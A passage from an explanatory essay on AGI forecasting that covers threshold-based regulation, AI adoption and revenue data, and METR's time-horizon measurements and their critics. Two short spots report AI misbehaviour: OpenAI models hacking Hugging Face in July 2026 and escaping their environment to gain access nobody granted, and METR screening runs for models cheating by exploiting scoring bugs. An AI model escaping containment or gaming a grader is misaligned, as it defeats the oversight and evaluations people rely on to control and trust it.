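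The result depends on the assumptions. If someone could repeat A every two years, three rounds would be worth 30, the same as the larger version of B, and most of the value would come sooner. A would be better whatever the median. But many projects keep some value after AGI arrives, which favours B.

The median can mislead too, because the yearly risk may not be constant, so people need the whole distribution to choose between A and B. In the version where B is worth 15, a median of 10 years and a constant risk give A an expected value of 8.7 and B 9.9, so B is better. Another forecaster with the same median might put a 5% chance on AGI in the first two years and 40% on the next four. A's expected value would then be 9.5 and B's 8.25, so A would be better.

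### Plans that wait for a capability

Some plans avoid dates by saying what to do once AI reaches a stated capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) proposes one for the developers of superintelligence. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best strategy is to move quickly until AI reaches AGI-level capability, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

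Amodei describes a similar approach to regulation. For several years, he writes, Anthropic and many safety advocates mostly supported policies that kept options open and prepared governments to react quickly. These included limits on chip exports, better data on jobs, and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. He thought binding safety rules would have been premature because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety framework, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up most of the effort while some of the biggest risks were left out.

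By June 2026 Amodei thought those policies were no longer enough. He proposed that independent testers check the largest models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biological weapons, for loss of human control, and for automated research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block a model that failed. Stricter rules could follow if AI became more dangerous, but he didn't want to write them all in advance.

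Plans like these can fail if AI improves faster than governments respond. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an "amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. If lawmakers wait to draft a law until a model passes the agreed threshold, the law may come too late to prevent the danger.

Setting the threshold lower gives more warning, but deciding how low to set it requires a forecast of how fast the dangerous ability will grow, even if nobody names a year. If the ability doubles every six months and the response takes three years, the response has to start when the ability is at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the same threshold gives only 18 months' warning.

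New models can also jump past a threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A plan to respond at a score of 50% would have given no warning. Testing before release helps, but developers may already be using a powerful model internally. One of the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped it.

Preparation can shorten the response. If testers already have legal authority and trained staff, tightening a safety standard takes less time than creating an agency. Amodei suggests something similar for medicine, where a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Regulators could decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI simulation in place of an animal test, then adopt simulations as soon as they are good enough.

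Money is harder to use at the last minute. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, when the funder learns the date and wants to spend all the remaining money. But Forethought expects that if timelines are short, safety work will lack skilled people more than money, and a funder can't train researchers in a few months.

Forethought also expects that if AI research is automated late, AI will improve more slowly afterward, partly because the technical difficulties that delayed automation would also slow later progress. Institutions would then have more warning. Waiting for a capability to appear before acting is therefore riskier the closer AGI is. A government that considers short timelines a serious possibility has to hire its testers and pass the law that gives them authority before any model reaches the threshold.

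## The case for watching adoption instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in May 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of capability brings a sudden change in AI's effects on the world. In their view, the effects come gradually as people and organisations put AI to use, so adoption is a better guide to those effects than benchmark scores or AGI dates. This is also an argument against plans to regulate AI once it reaches some threshold, since such plans assume that crossing the threshold will change something.

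Narayanan and Kapoor were writing shortly after OpenAI released o3, which some commentators were already calling AGI. They didn't find this unreasonable. A more competent system of the same design, able to search the web and run code as it reasoned, could plausibly meet several definitions of AGI. But they argued that a business, a government or a safety researcher couldn't work out what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

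### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and using it had immediate consequences for the war. With AGI, they expect people to disagree about whether a given system qualifies, and they expect the economy to look much the same the day after its release.

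It will look the same because a capable model is only one of the things a company needs. Someone has to turn the model into a reliable product, workers have to learn to use it, managers have to reorganise the work, and legislators may have to change the law. Economists call these complementary innovations. In May 2025 nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, though the task is trivial for a person. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy after the main technical advances. Even in the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

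They also don't expect AGI to cause sudden mass unemployment. As AI makes some tasks cheap, those tasks lose value and people move to tasks AI can't yet do, so what counts as "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI keeps changing.

The last step in the argument is to distinguish capability from power. They define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A brilliant AI could not do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Whether AI outperforms people at such work therefore depends on law and custom as well as on the model, and no laboratory test can settle it in advance. They apply the same reasoning to danger, arguing that people can keep an AI system under human oversight however capable it becomes, because people decide what access it gets.

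Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit. They want early-warning systems for this, though they don't think any definition of AGI would provide one. An early-warning system has to measure what models can do, so even on their view someone should keep watching at least one capability.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses that had at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has since reached 25.0%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

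A quarter sounds low partly because the survey counts a corner shop the same as a large corporation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but these firms had 32% of the employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives a much higher figure. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people surveyed around the world said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but many of them worked for companies with revenue of more than $1 billion.

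Surveys of workers can show how often people use AI as well as whether they use it. The polling company Gallup tracks this in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's figures for a year earlier.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| US businesses using AI | 18% (Nov 2025–Jan 2026) | 25.0% (late 2026) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*; Lichtenberg |
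| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (Aug 2025) | 53% (Aug 2026) | Kemp; Gallup |
| US employees using AI at work daily | 10% (Aug 2025) | 16% (Aug 2026) | Kemp; Gallup |
| Respondents at large companies that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents reporting any AI contribution to operating profit | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |

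Daily use rose by more than half in a year, but five in six employees still don't use AI every day. Those who use it seem mostly to fit it into their existing work. Among employees whose organisations have introduced AI, 65% told Gallup it had improved their productivity, while only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect at an early stage.

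### Profits and productivity

The flat 37% in the last row is the best-known evidence that AI's effects are lagging behind its use. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Some may be overestimating, since *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that American executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. Alternatively, the time saved may not turn into anything a company can sell.

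Profit is an imperfect measure, though. If every company in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them to lower their prices, and profits may not rise. The gains should then appear in national productivity, which is output per hour of work.

American productivity has grown faster than usual in recent years, and economists disagree about how much of this comes from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the national figures, which he thought showed signs of AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but that this explained little of the national increase, most of which came from a small set of industries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane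 and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve attribute the rise mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The Washington think tank CSIS goes further in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, arguing that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle.

The economist Jason Furman (2026) takes a position in between. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, he sees a small increase in productivity from AI but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The evidence seems to support that, but we can't infer much from it about the long run, because a slow start is consistent with very different futures. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far but think large and lasting ones are likely.

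Furman's main calculation complicates the view that AI's economic effects depend on its use. He uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Companies are building and investors are buying shares largely because of what they expect AI to do later. Similarly, Goldman Sachs's economists estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, whereas companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the layoff count misses jobs that employers leave unfilled. Still, some of AI's largest economic effects so far come from forecasts of its future, and a change in those forecasts could reverse them without any change in adoption.

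### What the revenue figures add

Surveys that count users give equal weight to a person who asks a chatbot one question a week and a company that runs thousands of agents. Revenue reflects both how many customers there are and how much they use AI. Few technologies have found paying customers as quickly as AI has. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year up to early 2026, and OpenAI's grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

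OpenAI's growth then stopped, with annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its hopes, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. To calculate annualised revenue, OpenAI adds up its active subscriptions and estimates what customers will spend over a year based on their recent usage. A flat figure therefore means that existing customers are not using much more, new ones are not arriving fast enough, or both.

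The sources mainly blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, which can't explain October because the model came out in November. If they are even partly right, though, neither side's account fits the episode easily. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but this record result didn't bring in customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have predicted. Yet if customers spend less than expected because a model disappoints them, then model quality matters a great deal to adoption, even if benchmarks measure it badly.

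One company's revenue is also a poor measure of total demand. Some spending may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which Landymore describes as dominating the market for business customers. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But demand must grow a lot to justify the investment. Furman puts American spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, nearly 17 times OpenAI's annualised revenue.

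### Effects that need few users

The vulnerability figures for 2026 are a problem for the adoption argument. The number of published software flaws more than doubled, mostly because of AI, in a year when at least three-quarters of American businesses reported no recent use of it. A few security teams with good models were enough to produce that increase. A single attacker can also do a great deal of harm.

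Research can work the same way, because people need to solve a problem only once. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. If AI also speeds up AI research, the effect could be large even while only a handful of companies use it this way.

Even in ordinary offices, a small share of workers can get much of the benefit from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. Only 9% of workers said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and that group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A survey that reports only the share of workers using AI would not show this concentration.

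Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that discovering something is different from benefiting from it. Maintainers still have to fix the software flaws, and people have to take up a new theorem or drug candidate. This reply is good for most benefits but much weaker for harms, because defenders have to get thousands of organisations to act, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't.

Their distinction between capability and power has a similar weakness. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they gained access that nobody had chosen to give them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues more generally that intelligence tends to bring power, since powerful people hire clever ones and an AI could hire people too. OpenAI's staff designed the environment the models escaped from, and a better design might have held them. But how good the design has to be depends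 on how capable the models are, so people can't decide how much power to allow an AI without also measuring its capability.

### Whether software agents will spread faster

Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades depends on comparing AI with technologies such as electricity. oliviahelens thinks smartphones, search engines and social media, which took years rather than decades, are better comparisons. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that the people in the 2024 study used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. oliviahelens objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies whose own software calls an AI model directly, and probably misses the heaviest users.

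The Census Bureau's figures suggest that light use, at least, will spread within years. The share of businesses using AI rose by seven percentage points in about a year. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by about the middle of 2030. Businesses have also been adopting AI faster than they planned, and the latest share was 2.3 points above what they had predicted six months earlier.

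Agents could shorten the slower stage, in which companies reorganise around the technology, by doing some of that work. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, a job that would once have taken a team of programmers months. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents.

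At smaller companies, however, the share of respondents who reported scaling up agents stayed at about 22%. These companies can buy the same models as large ones, so something other than capability must be holding them back. Cost may be one reason, since about a fifth of all respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. Management may be another. Gallup finds that only 26% of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI, and that employees whose managers actively support its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it often. This doesn't prove that support causes use, because managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful.

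oliviahelens accepts that institutions are slow but says this reveals something about the institutions, not about AI. For predicting what happens to jobs or growth over the next few years, though, the institutions matter as much as the technology. A faster route would be for new companies built around AI to take customers from old ones, so that the old ones never have to change. National surveys would be slow to show this, because a new company with ten employees and a thousand agents would count as one small business.

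### What adoption data would favour each side

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI use should become common well before it changes how most businesses work. By the early 2030s, most businesses would say they use AI, but few employees would say it had transformed their organisation. The companies that gained most would be those that had redesigned their work, and McKinsey already finds that the 6% of respondents with the largest gains tend to work for such companies. The share reporting any effect on profit would rise slowly or not at all, even in a year when models improved enormously. That share stayed flat between 2025 and 2026.

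If capability matters more, spending and daily use should jump within months of a much better release, and small companies should start to catch up once agents need less setup. Productivity should rise most in the industries that use AI most, and by enough to explain most of the national increase, which Cakir Melek and Miller did not find. The delay between a new ability and its economic effects should also shrink with each generation of models.

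The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, and about half as many reported in 2026 that it had. Announced layoffs that American employers attributed to AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, then fell to 1,265 by October, the lowest of the year, while the models kept improving. Employers may have overstated AI's role in May or understated it in October, so hiring in the occupations that use AI most would be better evidence than the reasons companies give.

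## Progress measured by the length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measure of how fast models improve is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the same success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours.

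*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's chart of horizons against release dates helped start the campaign to slow AI development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders supported. The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Unlike a transistor count, a time horizon is an estimate that depends on METR's tasks, its human testers and a statistical model.

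### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version had 170 tasks, and the second, published in January 2026, had 228. The tasks range from looking up a fact to completing projects that take a person up to 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

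A long task has to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements, gives a set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems as an example that doesn't qualify, since METR would count it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

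METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

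These times could be too long or too short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's testers earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for beating all the others, and that METR thinks this pushes the times towards the fastest a person could manage. But the testers are new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR believes its times probably overstate how long an expert would need at work.

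Next, METR connects a model to the software tools it needs and runs it six times on each task. Programs and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The results are a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a curve to them:

P(success) = σ(a(log H − log t))

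Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and a describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals H, the expression inside σ is zero, so the model's probability of success is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of runs on 24-minute tasks and 20% of runs on 10-hour tasks. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so H is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(24 × 600) = 120 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the length grows by a factor of 25, so a is ln 16 / ln 25, or about 0.86. The curve then predicts success rates of 64% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

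METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is 24 minutes in this example. The gap between the example's two horizons is realistic, since Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons when they introduced the method. The formula for the 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/a), as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. Both horizons are calculated from H and a, so the 80% horizon is not a separate check on the 50% one. METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limits that getting better at very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the new successes make the whole curve flatter.

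Finally, METR plots each frontier model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

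The model is also expected to fail half the time on 12-hour tasks, so people can't hand it that much work and rely on the result. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as in the example above, its 80% horizon would be about 2.4 hours and its 99% horizon only three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would spoil the estimate.

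A model with a 50% success rate also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if every attempt were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% suggests, but someone who learns which tasks a model can do may be able to rely on it for those.

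The 12-hour figure also doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some fields, such as video understanding, where METR found little correlation between how long a task took people and whether a model succeeded.

Even the software tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness. The average task has 3.2, and none has more than eight. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks. Task length is also based on how long the work takes a newcomer to the project. A task that takes a freelancer 12 hours might take a member of the project's own team an afternoon, so a 12-hour horizon could correspond to much less than 12 hours of the team member's work.

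### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was more confident that the rate was somewhere between one and four doublings a year. The next two updates showed faster growth, still within that range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used an enlarged set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, which used much longer tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

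If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) each month and 2^(12/d) each year. The table includes a second estimate, from January 2026, for models released since 2024.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per month | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 10.4% | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 17.5% | 6.9 times |
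| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) | 26.9% | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 21.2% | 10 times |

Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The main figures of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't necessarily show steady acceleration. METR's results on the old tasks help separate the two effects. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, for mostly the same models. When METR re-measured two versions of GPT-4 on the new tasks, their horizons fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks are spread a little differently in difficulty. For the whole period since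 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with both sets, which METR rounds to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.

The January result also does not independently confirm the first one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two releases share 155 tasks and even some runs.

There is better evidence that growth sped up around 2024, the year the first reasoning model appeared. Since then the doubling time has been 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones, both far below 196 days, although these estimates are based on few models. The November figure of about 110 days doesn't show a further acceleration. It is within the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023, and it is longer than the 89 days since 2024. Some news reports of the update gave METR's original finding as four months instead of seven, which made the change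 look smaller, but the comparison with January is more useful.

### Why the top of the scale is uncertain

METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November rate of growth, that range covers 13 months of progress. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier with a horizon of one hour, was proportionally much narrower, from 32 to 106 minutes.

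Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR can estimate the length at which a model fails half the time only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 reliably solved four, sometimes solved another ten, and never solved the other five. A flaw in one or two of those five could change the estimate a great deal, and the suite contained few harder tasks that could show whether the true horizon was 12 hours or 60.

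METR had tried to prevent this in January by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and the upper end of its interval was more than five times the central estimate.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. If people tend to overestimate how long very long tasks take, the horizons of the newest models will be too high while those of older models stay about right, and growth will look faster than it is. Underestimating would have the opposite effect. Measuring times is expensive. Four attempts at a 30-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses, and some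 might fail.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then did not update the chart for about six months. Some prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon in that period, so the trend was hardest to see when many people were most interested in it.

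The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that need judgment, and that models did much worse on the open-ended ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The old suite couldn't have shown this because no task in it was as long as a 40-hour week.

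A horizon of one working week also fits the earlier measurements. It would mean that the horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for Astra in September 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in a little over 18 months, or one every 3.4 months. This rough calculation mixes two sets of tasks, but it suggests that the fast growth since 2024 continued through most of 2026.

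Longer tasks don't solve the problem of estimating how long a person would take, because those estimates are harder to check for a task of several weeks than for one of several hours. METR seems to recognise this difficulty, since the full title of its update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether very long tasks exist in the sense METR needs. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people couldn't usefully share the work. But a team with a month-long software project can write a design document and divide the work, and may finish sooner than one person could. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

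If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a month of one person's work would count as a week if a team could finish it in a week.

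### Checking the human times and the scale

METR's published trend treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Their uncertainty intervals widened by 14%, and if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

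The doubling time can be robust even though the horizon estimates are not. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, from GPT-4's to Astra's, and the trend line moves up without changing slope. For Claude Opus 4.6, an error by a factor of 2.3 would mean a horizon of either 5 or 28 hours instead of 12. At the November rate of growth, that would shift the date when models reached a given level by only about four months in either direction.

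METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Its horizons for recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

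Nguyen and Fithian checked a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They applied a method from school exam design to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student at the same time. METR assumes a straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve. When they predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit, their best estimates were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures they used.

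The curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. The correction mostly affects models from GPT-4's generation, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

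Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons, so the steady rise is not just a product of the conversion. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) noted that many other curves also fit the success rates reasonably well and still give exponential growth.

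The flat stretch does matter for the newest results, because a similar one could occur among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stopped at 30 hours, and they warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly beyond that. If 100-hour tasks turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour tasks, a model's horizon could triple with very little improvement in the model. METR's November suite extends into this range, so its newest horizons need the same check.

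### Whether the growth is an S-curve

Exponential growth in the real world usually ends. A new technology often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) argued that an S-curve fit METR's data at least as well as an exponential, and that the bend had already passed. The paper said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that its purpose was to show how fragile the forecasts were.

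They took METR's 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its bend on June 6, 2025. It missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on a typical model, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to how horizons will grow in the future. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors in minutes, so the recent models, with their long horizons, count for far more than the early ones. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

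The S-curve implies a ceiling on the time horizon, which can be checked against the later models. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when it bends. In METR's data at the time, the best horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 minutes in July, so it was about 100 minutes at the bend in early June. The ceiling should therefore be about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The next record was Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper came out, but their data did not include it. The interval was very wide and included values under 200 minutes, so the result didn't settle the question. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours on the enlarged set of tasks. Changing to those tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and if the ceiling rose as much, it would be about five hours. Even the bottom of Opus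 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above that. A horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra would be about eight times the adjusted ceiling. No plausible error in the human times would explain a difference that large, so the S-curve with its bend in June 2025 was wrong.

Growth may still level off even though one S-curve failed. METR had rejected S-curves partly because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so fitting one to that part alone can produce very different ceilings after small changes in the data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss found that four different growth curves matched METR's January data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Any argument for a slowdown or for continued growth therefore needs support from outside METR's data.

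Ge and colleagues suggest that recent progress combines the base model from initial training with the reasoning that developers add afterwards. In their second model, each of these technologies follows its own S-curve, and their effects multiply. As one levels off, the other can sustain growth, so the total can look exponential for years. Growth stops once both level off, unless developers find a third technology to add.

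When Ge and colleagues fitted this version to the data, the bend came in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The single curve's failure doesn't rule this version out, but the same kind of calculation can test it. An S-curve can't double after its bend. Both curves had reached their bends by June 2026, so their combined effect could not grow fourfold after that. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow fourfold by the middle of January 2027. If METR's next measurements show that it has, the two-part model will also be wrong, at least with these bend dates.

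## Combined benchmark scores and whether progress shows each month

METR stopped updating its chart for about six months in 2026 because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less prone to this problem because it can rely on newer, harder benchmarks as older ones saturate. Epoch AI could therefore keep scoring models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 during the gap.

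Even an index that covers nearly every model release mostly doesn't show progress from one month to the next, because a month's progress is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Nobody can simply average benchmark scores, because developers test different models on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for the index, gives every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

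score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short range of ability, and the slope is steep.

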